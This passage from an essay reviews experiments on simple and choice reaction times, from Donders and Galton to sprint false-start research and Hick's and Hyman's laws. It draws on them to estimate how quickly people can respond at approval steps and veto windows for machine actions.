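# How fast people can respond: limits from simple reaction, choice and dual-task experiments, and what they mean for human approval

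## What a reaction time measures

Reaction time is the time from the onset of a signal to the start of a person's response, or to the key press that records it. Physiologists began to measure it around 1850, when many scholars still believed that thought took no time. Psychologists have since used it to study what happens between perceiving something and acting on it. The measurements also have a practical use, because a machine that needs a person's approval before it acts can act no faster than the person can respond.

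Suppose a program proposes to transfer some money and shows the request on a screen, next to two buttons marked "approve" and "reject". This is an approval step, a point at which a machine's proposed action waits for a person to accept or reject it. Some systems instead have a veto window, a limited period in which a person can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. In both cases, some time passes between the request appearing and the person pressing a button. Some of this delay is easy to remove. A clearer layout shortens the reading, and keeping a finger on the button removes the time needed to reach it. But light still has to act on the retina, nerves have to carry signals to the brain, the person has to recognise the request and choose a button, and nerves have to carry the command to the finger. How much of the delay would remain with the best possible training and equipment?

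Nerve conduction accounts for only a small part of a reaction time. The German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz stimulated a person's skin at two points, one closer to the brain than the other, and the person signalled with the hand as soon as possible each time. Helmholtz attributed the difference in time to the extra length of nerve, which gave a speed of about 200 feet (60 metres) a second. In *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* (1868), the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders objected that this assumes the brain takes equally long wherever the stimulus comes from. Helmholtz's co-worker Baxt stimulated the nerve to the thumb muscles directly, with no mental process involved, and measured a speed of 33 metres a second, about half the earlier figure. Even at the lower speed, a signal takes only a few hundredths of a second to travel between head and hand.

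Eye movements show the same gap. Radboud University's course text *Reaction Times* adds up the delays along the shortest known route from the retina to the eye muscles. Cells in the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, respond about 40 milliseconds after a target appears, and electrical stimulation there moves the eyes about 20 milliseconds later. The total is about 60 milliseconds, but people take about 260 on average to look at a target that appears suddenly. The text attributes most of the difference to deciding.

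### Donders's three tasks

Donders wanted to time that central part. He listed twelve steps between stimulus and recorded signal, from the action on the sense organ to the muscle overcoming the resistance of the apparatus. From what he knew of conduction speeds, he concluded that the mental steps took less than a tenth of a second, but he could not rule out that they took no time at all. He therefore added a mental step to the task and measured how much longer the response took.

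In the best-known version, a colleague called out a syllable and Donders repeated it as fast as he could. An instrument recorded both voices on a rotating cylinder, beside the trace of a tuning fork that vibrated 261 times a second, so he could measure the delay by counting vibrations. He tested three conditions, which psychologists still use under the names in the table. The times in the table come from three series on a single evening.

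| Task | What Donders had to do | Mean (ms) | Fastest (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction | Repeat a syllable that he knew in advance | 201 | 170.5 |
| Choice reaction | Repeat whichever syllable he heard | 284 | 237.5 |
| Go/no-go | Repeat one agreed syllable and stay silent at the others | 237 | 212.6 |

In a simple reaction task, the person knows the signal and the response in advance, but not when the signal will come. Donders noticed that this response depends little on what the signal is, since a person waiting tensely for a light will also react to a sound or a knock. The go/no-go task requires the person to recognise the signal. Donders reasoned that it does not require choosing a response, because the mouth is already set for the one syllable it may have to say. A choice reaction task requires both recognising the signal and choosing a response.

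Donders subtracted the simple reaction time from the go/no-go time to estimate how long it took to recognise the syllable, and the go/no-go time from the choice time to estimate how long it took to select the response. He averaged the results from the means and from the fastest trials, and got 39 milliseconds for recognition and 36 for selection. The selection figure is less reliable than it looks, because it is based on 38 responses by one man and comes to 47 milliseconds from the means but 25 from the fastest trials. The combined time for recognition and selection is better supported, because four other people who repeated vowel sounds took between 69 and 88 milliseconds longer when they did not know the sound in advance. But this time varies with the task. When five people had to answer a red light with the right hand and a white light with the left, the extra time averaged 154 milliseconds.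 Donders thought this was because repeating a sound is a lifelong habit, whereas he had just made up the pairing of colours with hands.

Later psychologists compressed the twelve steps into three stages. Perception identifies the signal. Response selection links the identified signal to the action it calls for. Execution prepares the movement and carries it out. Donders called response selection the determination of the will, and Hommel (2001) remarks in *In the beginning was the act* that the vocabulary has changed more than the idea. According to Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, this stage can serve only one task at a time, a hypothesis known as the central bottleneck. In the money-transfer case, perception covers reading the request and execution covers the finger's movement. Judging whether the transfer is a good idea is a separate matter that may take seconds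 or minutes, and the simple laboratory tasks leave it out by design.

Subtracting one task's reaction time from another's gives the length of the added stage only if adding it leaves the other stages unchanged. Adding a choice may change them. For example, someone who does not yet know which hand to use cannot prepare the movement as fully, so some of the extra time is spent executing the movement.

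Recordings from the brain suggest that this does happen. Danek and Mordkoff (2011), in *Unequal motor durations under simple-, go/no-go, and choice-RT tasks*, timed the last part of the process, from the brain activity that marks the preparation of one hand to the response itself. This part was shorter in simple reaction than in go/no-go or choice tasks, although a similar earlier study had found no such difference. In *An Electrophysiological Study of the Insertion of Overt Response Choice*, a second possible response reduced people's muscular readiness before the signal, and it lengthened the preparation of the response much more than its selection. The same work raises the more basic objection that a go/no-go task already contains a choice, between acting and holding back. Donders still seems to have been right that the choice task includes an extra process, since *An ERP study of cognitive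 architecture and the insertion of mental processes* (2011) reports activity over motor areas of the brain that develops during choice reactions and is absent in go/no-go. But subtracting one average reaction time from another does not give the duration of that process.

In the 1960s, the psychologist Saul Sternberg developed a safer way to test for stages. The experimenter keeps the task the same and makes one part harder at a time, so no stage has to be removed. *Timing the Brain* (Posner, 2005) describes an experiment by Stanislas Dehaene in which people judged whether a number was above or below five. Dehaene varied whether the number appeared as a digit or a word, how far it was from five, and which hand gave the answer. Each change had its own effect on response time, and the effects added up. For example, reading a word took the same extra time whichever hand responded. This is the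 expected result if the stages follow one another, so it supports the three-stage picture for simple judgements of this kind.

### Counting alternatives in bits

Choice tasks differ in how many signals might appear, and researchers often express this number in bits. A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely alternatives occurred, such as which of two lights came on. With eight equally likely lights, seeing which one came on gives three bits, because it takes three halvings (eight to four, four to two, two to one) to single out one light. In general, *N* equally likely signals carry log₂ *N* bits.

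Bits measure a choice by its number of alternatives, regardless of how hard each one is to make out. A choice between "approve" and "reject" is therefore at most one bit, whether the request is a single word or a page of small print.

### Averages, fast responses and floors

A person's reaction time varies from one trial to the next. In an example from the Radboud course text, one participant looked at bright targets in a fully predictable place, and their eyes started moving after 146 to about 270 milliseconds. Plots of many reaction times typically rise steeply on the left and have a long tail of slow responses on the right. This tail usually makes the mean longer than the most common time.

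The fast end of such a distribution, for example the quickest five per cent of responses, shows how fast people were on their best trials. The floor is the shortest time in which a person can make a response that depends on the signal. The quickest response in an experiment is not necessarily the floor, partly because more trials give more chances for an unusually fast response. Donders therefore insisted that two series must be very large, or at least equally large, before one compares their fastest times. He still valued those times highly because he considered them the least disturbed by distraction.

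The more serious problem is anticipation, where a person guesses when the signal will come and starts responding before it could have affected them. Participants know that a signal is coming, and if it always comes after the same pause, they can learn when to press. A lucky press might land 20 milliseconds after the signal, and some clumsy participants in Donders's experiments occasionally responded before it. The formal definition counts all of these as reaction times, even the negative ones. If they stayed in the data, the "shortest possible" response would be as short as the luckiest guess, so experimenters have to exclude them before estimating a minimum.

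It is hard to stop people from responding before they have recognised the signal. Donders considered leaving long gaps between signals, such as a minute, and giving no warning, but people were then often less alert and seldom reached their best times. The go/no-go task let him detect guessing. If someone answered a single syllable that called for silence, he threw out the whole series, because he could no longer be sure that the person had waited to recognise the syllable on the other trials. Choice tasks offer a similar check. With two equally likely signals, a blind guess is right half the time, so for every wrong guess there is probably another that passes for a very fast correct response. *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004), a textbook draft, describes how accuracy changes as people take longer to respond. At first it does not improve, because they have no information from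 the signal yet, and the point where it starts to climb is the lower limit on reaction time.

Many researchers discard responses faster than a set cut-off. In *A double-blind, placebo-controlled study evaluating the effects of caffeine and L-theanine*, the software ignored any simple reaction under 150 milliseconds. *Asymmetric Dopaminergic Degeneration and Attentional Resources in Parkinson's Disease* excluded all responses under 250 milliseconds in a task with three buttons. Such rules are reasonable for comparing drugs or patients, but the resulting data cannot show the fastest response people can make, because any response faster than the cut-off is left out.

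Anticipation is also a concern at approval steps, where it is harder to detect. If 98 of every 100 requests are sound, someone who presses "approve" as soon as each request appears, without reading it, will be right 98 times out of 100. A supervisor who did not know what to look for would see nothing wrong with the speed or the score.

The three measures also matter to different degrees in the two kinds of system. At an approval step the machine waits, so a slow response adds delay, and the mean determines the total delay over a long run of requests. In a veto window, a slow response comes too late to stop the action. A window as long as the average reaction time would often close too early, so the designer needs to know about the slow tail. The floor matters only for windows shorter than it, where nobody can stop the action in response to what the screen shows.

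### The conditions in the laboratory

All of these times come from people in favourable circumstances. *Modern Mental Chronometry* (Meyer, Osman and colleagues, 1988) describes the usual trial. It begins with a warning, such as a light or a tone, followed by a brief pause to maximise the person's alertness and attention, and then the signal appears. Experimenters often add feedback and payments for speed and accuracy, and participants usually practise before the measurements that count. They have nothing else to do, and they know where to look and which responses are possible.

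Surprise, inattention and interruption add to the response times measured in such experiments. Donders observed that distraction at the moment of the signal is "always punished with prolongation of the process", in the translation quoted in Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders*. His distracted participants were still sitting in front of the apparatus, but a person who is answering an e-mail when the transfer request appears must first notice the request, and none of the times above includes that step.

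## Simple reactions and how far below 200 milliseconds they can go

A simple reaction involves no reading and no choosing between responses, so an approval takes at least as long. People generally respond more slowly as alternatives are added (Hick's law). The average simple reaction time is a useful baseline for approvals, and the fastest times show how little time people need to detect a signal and move.

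In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 volunteers aged 18 to 65 in Rotorua, New Zealand. A black-and-white bull's-eye appeared for 200 milliseconds on the left or right of a screen, and people pressed the same mouse button wherever it appeared. Each person did 20 practice trials and then 120 test trials, which took about four minutes.

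The researchers also measured the delays in their own equipment. Using a light sensor, they found that the picture appeared on the screen 11.0 milliseconds after the computer sent it. They took the mouse apart, simulated presses electronically, and found that the computer registered each one 6.8 milliseconds late. Every recorded reaction time therefore includes 17.8 milliseconds of equipment delay.

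Woods and colleagues found a mean reaction time of 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the equipment delay. After this correction, people aged 18 to 24 averaged about 200 milliseconds and people aged 59 to 65 just over 220. Across the whole sample, reaction time rose by 0.55 milliseconds per year of age, but age accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation between people. Sex and education had no significant effect. People slowed down during the four-minute test, from 228 milliseconds in the first 20 trials to 237 in the last 20.

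A person's reaction times typically had a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds across trials, so single responses under 200 milliseconds must have been common. The software rejected every response under 110 milliseconds, so the data cannot show the shortest possible reaction time. Some guesses probably still got past the cut-off. People who pressed at the wrong time more often also had shorter average reaction times, and Woods and colleagues think this is because some of these people's guesses happened to land just after a signal.

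### Splitting the time into detection and movement

The same volunteers had also tapped a button at their own pace in a test that day, which let the researchers estimate how long each person took to press it without waiting for a signal. They subtracted this movement time, about 100 milliseconds, from each person's reaction time. That left an average of 131 milliseconds for detecting the bull's-eye, or 120 without the screen delay. Detection time did not change with age, so Woods and colleagues concluded that older people are slower mainly because they take longer to move.

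This is Donders's subtraction again, with the same weakness. If the movement in the tapping test were part of the reaction, a person who took 10 milliseconds longer to tap should also take about 10 milliseconds longer to react. The published correlations imply a difference of only about 3 milliseconds. Pressing a button in a steady rhythm evidently differs from pressing it in response to a signal. The figure of 131 milliseconds is reasonable as a rough average, but the conclusion about ageing is less secure because it depends on subtracting the full tapping time.

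A second experiment, with 189 people aged 18 to 82 in California, replicated the main results. They used identical equipment and averaged 238 milliseconds, or 220 after correction. Reaction time rose by 0.45 milliseconds per year of age, and the estimated detection time was 138 milliseconds. After allowing for age, the Californians were about 10 milliseconds slower than the New Zealanders. Woods and colleagues attribute this to slightly longer and more variable waits between signals.

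### Why other studies report slower reactions

Averages in other large studies range from 233 milliseconds, in a US national health survey of 4,896 adults, to 397 milliseconds, in a sample of 196 people aged 20 to 89. Equipment probably explains part of the difference, since screens, mice and software can together add as much as 100 milliseconds. In one study that Woods and colleagues list, the same 150 people averaged 256 milliseconds on a response box and 274 on a personal computer.

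The tasks also differed. Several of the slower studies gave people only 8 practice trials and 20 real ones, with waits of up to three seconds. One of them, which averaged 358 milliseconds, tested only people aged 55. Stiff buttons, dim signals and different rules for discarding slow responses could all have contributed, but many studies did not report these details. Woods and colleagues concede that they cannot fully explain the spread.

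The delay from the equipment is therefore worth measuring in an approval step, along with the person's reaction time. Woods and colleagues used a gaming mouse that needed only 2 millimetres of movement, whereas a standard mouse can add 20 milliseconds or more before the computer registers a press.

### The dispute over Galton's figures

The English scientist Francis Galton measured reactions to a visual signal between 1884 and 1893, and people aged 18 to 60 had averages of only 181 to 189 milliseconds. Modern averages are slower, which some psychologists have taken as evidence that minds work more slowly than in Victorian times, and even that intelligence has declined.

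A simpler explanation is that Galton recorded each person's fastest time instead of their average. Dodonova and Dodonov argued from his notebooks that he gave each person three trials and wrote down the fastest. If a person's times are normally distributed, the fastest of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations below their mean, or about 42 milliseconds if the standard deviation is 50 milliseconds. Woods and colleagues estimated that this made Galton's figures 35 to 43 milliseconds too low. His visitors' true averages would then have been around 216 to 232 milliseconds, no faster than the New Zealanders.

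Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy (2015), in *The Victorians were still faster than us*, accepted this kind of correction but still calculated that reactions had slowed by 22.8 milliseconds in a century. They compared an adjusted average of 208.5 milliseconds for Galton's younger visitors with three British samples of similar age from the 1980s. After their own corrections for equipment and procedure, the modern averages were 225, 231 and 238 milliseconds.

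This evidence is weak. The corrections to the modern samples are as large as 63 milliseconds, nearly three times the slowing they are supposed to reveal. The three modern studies also differ by 13 milliseconds although they took place within eight years, far too short a time for a generational change. The comparison also leaves out the New Zealanders, whose two youngest groups averaged 200 and 203 milliseconds after a correction for delays that the researchers had measured directly, slightly faster than the adjusted Galton figure. So there is little reason to think that people used to be faster, or that ordinary people can sustain an average of 185 milliseconds.

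### From the signal to the key

People react faster to sound than to light. In Donders's day, the usual round figures were a sixth of a second for hearing and a fifth for sight, a difference of about 33 milliseconds. Much of the difference arises in the sense organs, because hair cells in the ear turn vibration into nerve signals almost at once, while the light-sensitive cells of the eye depend on a slower chain of chemical reactions.

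In *Sprint starts and the minimum auditory reaction time*, Pain and Hibbs (2007) added up the shortest plausible delays for a sprinter reacting to a start signal one metre away. They took the nerve times from research on the startle reflex.

| Step | Time (ms) | Running total (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound travels one metre | 3 | 3 |
| Signal goes from the ear to the brainstem | up to 10 | 13 |
| Signal goes down the spinal cord and activates the muscle | 50 | 63 |
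| Tension in the muscle begins to change | 10 | 73 |
| Muscle and tendon stretch until they exert force | 5 to 10 | 78 to 83 |

This route bypasses the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain, where deliberate choices between actions largely take shape. Visual signals usually go through the cortex. The first signals from a flash reach the visual cortex after roughly 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the response there peaks later. *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action* reports a peak at about 106 to 114 milliseconds in a task with arrows, and a key press at about 265. On the motor side, a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex produces activity in the hand muscles after about 20 milliseconds, and the muscle then needs another 15 to 20 to exert force. Together, the first signals' travel to the visual cortex and these two motor delays take about 100 milliseconds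 at most. An average visual reaction takes 213 milliseconds, which leaves more than 100 for processing within the brain and for the movement of the finger and the key.

Faster nerves in the arm would therefore not help much. Tan, in *Exploring factors that contribute to between-subject variability of reaction time*, measured the conduction speed of a nerve at the elbow in healthy young adults and found no association with reaction time. Each person's reaction time was fairly consistent from day to day, so individuals really do differ, but the differences seem to come from something other than nerve conduction speed.

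### The strength of the signal and the length of the wait

People react faster to stronger signals, but with diminishing returns. The French psychologist Henri Piéron described this relation early in the twentieth century, and it is now known as Piéron's law:

*T* = *t*₀ + *k* · *I*^(−β)

Here *T* is the mean reaction time and *I* is the intensity of the signal. The constant *t*₀ is the time that remains however strong the signal is, *k* sets the size of the effect, and β determines how quickly it fades as intensity rises. Suppose β is 0.3 and a dim light gives a reaction time 80 milliseconds above *t*₀. A light ten times as bright would cut the excess to about 40 milliseconds, and one a hundred times as bright to about 20. The values differ between senses and tasks. On an approval screen, a faint notification slows the response, but making an already bright one brighter saves very little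 time. Woods and colleagues used large, bright, high-contrast signals, so their participants were probably already close to *t*₀.

Reaction time also depends on the wait before the signal. In the New Zealand experiment, each bull's-eye came 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8 seconds after the one before, with equal probability. People were 28 milliseconds slower after the shortest wait than after the longest, and the difference in the Californian experiment was 27 milliseconds. This makes sense if people prepare according to how likely the signal is at each moment. The chance is one in five at 1.0 seconds. If the signal has not yet appeared, the chance rises to one in four at 1.2 seconds, one in three at 1.4 and one in two at 1.6, and the signal is certain at 1.8.

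A longer wait does not always help. It helped in this design because it made the signal more predictable. If requests arrive at irregular times over an afternoon, the person cannot use the passing of time to predict the next one, and staying fully prepared for minutes at a stretch is difficult.

### False starts in sprinting

Sprinters have strong reasons to react as fast as possible, and thousands of their starts are on record. Under Scottish Athletics' *Key Rules and Regulations* (2026), the equipment in the starting blocks signals a possible false start whenever a reaction time is under 100 milliseconds. This limit is based on the assumption that nobody can react to the gun faster than that, so anyone who starts sooner must have guessed. Until 1990 the limit was 120 milliseconds.

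Pain and Hibbs tested the assumption with nine sprinters and former sprinters, who each made ten starts in each of four conditions. In one, they could guess when the signal would come, and in the other three they had to wait for it. The signal came at an unpredictable moment within a period of about three seconds. Sensitive force sensors in the blocks recorded when the athlete began to push.

Five of the nine averaged under 100 milliseconds in at least one of the conditions without guessing. The fastest averaged 82 milliseconds with his normal start, or 87 if two starts that were almost certainly guesses are left out. His remaining times had a standard deviation of only 4 milliseconds, compared with 78 when he was free to guess, so luck is a poor explanation for them. The researchers also recorded muscle activity in two of the athletes. In a normal start, many of their leg muscles became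 active about 60 to 65 milliseconds after the signal.

The international athletics federation had meanwhile commissioned its own research. In *IAAF Sprint start research project*, Komi, Ishikawa and Salmi (2009) tested seven national-level Finnish sprinters. According to the Deseret News article *What happened to Devon Allen*, the researchers recorded reactions as fast as 80 milliseconds and recommended lowering the limit to 80 or 85 milliseconds.

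Results from competitions seem to suggest the opposite. *On the Implications of a Sex Difference in the Reaction Times* (Lipps, Galecki and Ashton-Miller, 2011) examined the fastest valid start of each of the 425 sprinters at the 2008 Olympics and found none between 100 and 117 milliseconds. From the distribution, it estimated that the fastest plausible reactions were 109 milliseconds for men and 121 for women. *Effects of false start disqualification rules on response times* (Brosnan, Hayes and Harrison, 2017) used a different statistical model and proposed raising the limit to 115 milliseconds for men and 119 for women.

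Much of the disagreement is about what to time. Competition systems often register a start only when the push on the blocks exceeds a certain force, so the clock keeps running while the athlete builds up that force. Pain and Hibbs found that a simple force threshold added 26 milliseconds on average. Adding this to the 78 to 83 milliseconds in their table gives 104 to 109, close to the 109 milliseconds that Lipps and colleagues estimated for men. The threshold also explains much of the difference between men's and women's times. Lipps and colleagues calculated that women need about 7 per cent longer to reach the same force because their leg muscles are weaker on average.

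An even earlier sign of movement is a change in the force under the hands. Milloz, Harrison and Hayes (2020), in *Contribution of new start information system prototype to the false start detection*, timed 63 starts by 20 sprinters with a force plate under the hands and with a certified block system. The same starts averaged 67 milliseconds on the plate and 138 on the blocks. In ten starts that the blocks timed at 100 to 119 milliseconds, which the rules allow, the hands had begun to push after only 47 milliseconds on average. The researchers concluded that these athletes had probably guessed, because 47 milliseconds is too early for a reaction to the sound. But even the slower, apparently ordinary starts averaged 76 milliseconds on the plate, about the theoretical minimum. Most sprinters are unlikely to be that close to the limit, so the plate may be picking up small weight shifts before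 the reaction.

Differences in timing equipment can affect whether a runner is disqualified. At the 2022 World Championships, the American hurdler Devon Allen was disqualified for a reaction time of 99 milliseconds. Fiore, Schifano and Yan (2025), in *On Devon Allen's Disqualification at the 2022 World Track and Field Championships*, found that the same athletes recorded significantly faster reactions at that event than at the 2019 and 2023 championships or at national competitions in 2022. This suggests a difference in the timing system. They also modelled men's starts since 1999 and estimated that, if nobody deliberately jumped the gun, about one in 362 would be under 100 milliseconds and one in 14,600 under 80. The model cannot show which of the very fast starts were genuine, and its data included some starts that had led to disqualification.

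*Sprint Start Regulation in Athletics* (2021), a review of this research, criticises the lack of scientific evidence for the 100-millisecond rule. The experiments suggest that a trained person can start pushing about 80 to 85 milliseconds after a sound, and that the officially recorded reaction time depends heavily on the equipment. Reactions to sight are about 33 milliseconds slower, so a rough estimate for a comparable reaction to a light is 115 milliseconds. Pressing a key with a finger may take longer.

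These times don't include a decision, because the sprinter decides to run before the gun goes off and the sound only determines when the run starts. As Donders had noticed, almost any signal can trigger the response. The fastest athlete in Pain and Hibbs's experiment made four false starts in his first five attempts and complained that he could hear something clicking. He made far fewer after the researchers moved the remote control further away.

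### The fastest eye movements

The eyes can react to a light faster than the hand. In a 1984 study by Fischer and Ramsperger, participants looked at a small spot in the middle of the screen, which disappeared shortly before a target appeared to one side. Many of their eye movements began only about 100 milliseconds after the target appeared, much sooner than the average of about 260 milliseconds. Researchers call these movements express saccades, a saccade being a quick jump of the eyes from one point to another. Removing the spot early seems to help because looking steadily at something holds the eyes in place, and this hold weakens once the spot has gone.

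Unlike a sprinter, who always starts in the same direction, a person making an express saccade has to look to the correct side when the target can appear on the left or the right. Eye movements that begin within about 80 milliseconds of the target appearing are typically no more accurate than chance, so they are anticipations.

Even so, the person has very little to decide, because the target's position directly specifies the movement. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, links the two by a short route. Someone may therefore be looking at a new request a tenth of a second after it appears, but they will not have read any of it yet.

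### Movements released by a loud sound

A sudden, very loud noise can set off a prepared movement even faster. In the 1990s the neurologist Josep Valls-Solé and colleagues asked people to make a simple movement, such as bending back the wrist, as soon as they saw a signal. On a few trials they added a startling noise of about 130 decibels, and the muscles began the planned movement in under 80 milliseconds. *What Is the StartReact Effect?* (Carlsen and Maslovat, 2026) reviews the research that followed. The pattern of muscle activity was the same as in an ordinary response, so people were not just flinching, but some reported that the movement seemed to start by itself.

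Maslovat, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *Response triggering by an acoustic stimulus increases with stimulus intensity*, showed that a loud noise can trigger a movement against the person's intentions. Participants had to respond to a visual signal and knew that the sounds were irrelevant. When a 120-decibel sound came 300 milliseconds before the visual signal, they responded to the sound on 62 per cent of trials. The researchers also recorded a neck muscle that contracts when a person is startled. In responses triggered by a sound, the muscles making the movement became active after an average of 103 milliseconds if the neck muscle had reacted and 143 milliseconds if it had not. Loudness made no clear difference to the speed of the startled responses.

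The movement has to be ready in advance. *Early and Unintentional Release of Planned Motor Actions during Motor Cortical Preparation* compares a task in which people could predict when to move with one in which they had to react to a signal. Loud sounds close to the expected moment triggered the movement after a median of 91 to 114 milliseconds in the predictable task and 137 to 161 milliseconds in the reaction task.

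Researchers disagree about how this works. Some think that a loud sound speeds up the normal process of starting a movement through the cortex. Carlsen and Maslovat argue that much of the command comes from the brainstem region that produces the startle reflex. The best evidence for this may come from people with hereditary spastic paraplegia, a disease that damages the nerve fibres from the cortex to the spinal cord. Their leg reactions are normally slow, but a startling sound makes them about as fast as those of healthy people. In monkeys, activity in the motor cortex fell just after a startling sound, while activity in the brainstem rose.

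The person chooses the movement beforehand but does not choose to start it, which rules out using a startling alarm to speed up approvals. The noise might make someone with a finger ready on "approve" press it whatever the request was. In a veto window, it might make them stop a good action.

### Moving the finger electrically

A machine can also speed up a reaction by moving the person's finger. In electrical muscle stimulation, electrodes on the skin pass a current through a muscle and make it contract. *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration* (2022) describes an experiment, reported by Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes in 2019, in which people tapped a target on a tablet while receiving this stimulation. Stimulation 160 milliseconds after the target appeared made reactions about 80 milliseconds faster, and participants still tended to feel that they had moved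 the finger themselves. With earlier stimulation, they were more likely to feel that the machine had moved it.

The best timing for electrical muscle stimulation varies from person to person. In *Becoming a Rapid Shooter in a Game Using Embodied Electrical Muscle Stimulation* (2025), 13 people reacted to a visual signal in 238 milliseconds on average without stimulation, and faster with it. The study used their reaction times and their ratings of how much they felt in control to calculate a "sweet spot" for each person, which ranged from −4 to 122 milliseconds.

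Feeling in control of an action is different from controlling it. Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, looked for a way to measure this feeling without asking people about it. They used the fact that people usually perceive the time between their own deliberate action and its result as shorter than it is. Even a good measure of this kind would show only whether the action seems to the person like their own, not whether they had made a decision before the finger moved.

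In a simple reaction task, the machine can safely start the movement as soon as the signal appears, because there is only one correct response and the person has already agreed to make it. With two buttons, it would have to pick "approve" or "reject" before the person did, so the decision would be the machine's. To leave the choice with the person, it would have to wait for a sign that they had made it, such as the first electrical activity in the muscle. Waiting that long would leave little time to save. In the two sprinters whose muscles Pain and Hibbs recorded, the push on the blocks began only about 17 to 25 milliseconds after the first muscle activity.

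## Hick's law: how choice time grows with the number of alternatives

People take longer to choose a response when there are more responses to choose from. Someone at an approval step has to make this choice after the request appears, whereas a sprinter knows which movement to make before the gun goes off. In *Die zeitlichen Verhältnisse der Willensthätigkeit* (1885), Merkel wanted to time what he called the impulse of the will. He wrote that this time can be too short to measure exactly if people know beforehand how they will react, so he made the reaction depend on what the person saw.

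*Information Theory and Cognition* (Sayood, 2018) describes Merkel's experiment. People waited with all ten fingers on keys and lifted the finger that matched the numeral they saw. The Arabic numerals 1 to 5 stood for the fingers of the right hand, and the Roman numerals I to V for those of the left. Merkel varied the number of possible numerals, up to ten. Reaction times rose as he added more, but the last few numerals added much less time than the first few.

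In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick argued in *On the rate of gain of information* that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives because people take in information at a constant rate.

### Hick's formula and his ten lamps

Hick took his measure of information from the mathematical theory of communication that the American engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. By this measure, one of *n* equally likely signals carries log₂ *n* bits. If a person gains information at a constant rate, the time needed to identify the signal should be proportional to log *n*.

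This cannot be quite right, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A person with only one possible signal would react in no time at all. Hick's solution was to count one more alternative, "no signal yet". Even someone waiting for a single lamp has to tell whether it has come on. With *n* possible signals there are then *n* + 1 states to tell apart, and the formula becomes:

*T* = *K* · log(*n* + 1)

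Here *T* is the average reaction time and *K* is a constant that depends on the person and the task. The extra alternative, "no signal yet", is partly a convenience, because the formula gives it the same probability as each of the signals, although at most moments during the wait it is far more likely.

Hick tested the formula on Merkel's data and then on himself. He sat with his fingers on ten keys and pressed the one assigned to whichever of ten lamps came on. In some series he used fewer lamps. He recorded more than 2,400 reactions, after at least 8,000 for practice. To get times for error-free performance, he practised with each number of lamps until he completed a block without a mistake, then took his data from the next block. The formula fitted his data well with *K* at 0.518 seconds, using logarithms to base 10. Merkel's data gave a slightly different constant.

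The table shows the times given by Hick's formula. The last column shows the times given by a rival formula, explained below, which match Hick's at two and ten alternatives.

| Alternatives (*n*) | log₂(*n* + 1) | Hick's formula (ms) | Fixed time plus log₂ *n* (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 156 | 121 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 247 | 247 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 362 | 373 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 539 | 539 |

Going from one lamp to two adds 91 milliseconds to the choice time, while going from four to ten adds 177 milliseconds, or only about 30 for each extra lamp.

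A slope of 0.518 seconds per unit of log₁₀ equals 0.156 seconds per bit, or 6.4 bits a second. Hick gave a round figure of about five bits a second, which also had to cover his other experiments. The rate depends on whether one counts the extra alternative as well as the lamps. If only the lamps count, the same formula implies 4.0 bits a second with two lamps, 5.5 with four and 6.2 with ten.

Hick's formula also has no separate term for the time that nerves and muscles need. The whole reaction time counts as time spent gaining information, even though the signal's journey to the visual cortex and the command's journey to the finger take up to a tenth of a second however many lamps there are. Many later researchers therefore use this version:

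*T* = *a* + *b* · log₂ *n*

The constant *a* is the time for a reaction without a choice, and *b* is the time added by each bit. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes*, which models decisions with simulated nerve cells, describes this version as more plausible because *a* can account for delays in the senses and muscles. It is hard to tell from the data which version is right, because their predictions are so close. If *a* is 121 milliseconds and *b* is 126, the two formulas agree at two and ten alternatives and differ by only 11 milliseconds at four. However, the slope is 126 milliseconds per bit in this version and 156 in the other, so slopes are comparable only between studies that use the same formula.

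### Hyman's test with rare and predictable signals

Hick varied the amount of information only by changing the number of lamps. More lamps also mean more places to look and more keys to remember, either of which could have slowed him down. The American psychologist Ray Hyman separated the amount of information from the number of alternatives in *Stimulus information as a determinant of reaction time* (1953). He tested four people for about three months, and each made about 15,000 reactions. He used eight lights from a larger array, the four in the corners and the four that formed a square in the middle. People responded to each light by saying its name.

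Hyman's first experiment repeated Hick's, with one to eight equally likely lights. In the second, some lights came on more often than others. A common light carries little information because people expect it, and a rare one carries a lot. A signal with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, and the average over all the signals is their entropy:

*H* = Σ *p* · log₂(1/*p*)

With two equally likely lights, *H* is 1 bit. If one of them comes on 90 per cent of the time, *H* falls to 0.47 bits. In the third experiment, Hyman made the order of the lights partly predictable. For example, if two lights are equally common overall but each signal has an 80 per cent chance of repeating the previous one, someone who has noticed the pattern gains only 0.72 bits from each signal.

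All three changes affected reaction time about as the theory predicted. Each person's average times lay close to a straight line when plotted against the number of bits. Across the four people, the intercepts (the times at *H* = 0) ranged from 160 to 212 milliseconds, and the slopes ranged from 127 to 215 milliseconds per bit, or 7.9 to 4.7 bits per second. Hick's own reactions had a slope of 126 milliseconds per bit in this version of the formula, about the same as that of Hyman's fastest participant.

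Sayood considers Hyman's result much stronger evidence than Hick's, because the match Hick found between reaction time and the logarithm of the number of lights could have been a coincidence. That seems right, since a theory based only on the number of lights would not predict that people speed up when one of two lights becomes more common.

The line fit individual lights less well. People named rare lights sooner than it predicted and common lights later. The average for a whole series can still fall on the line, because the two deviations cancel out. For a person with an intercept of 200 milliseconds and a slope of 150 milliseconds per bit, and two lights that come on 90 and 10 per cent of the time, the line predicts 223 milliseconds for the common light and 698 for the rare one, with an average of 270 over the series. If the actual times were 250 and 450, the average would also be 270,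 but the prediction for the rare light would be nearly 250 milliseconds too long. Entropy therefore predicts the average time over a series much better than the time for any particular signal.

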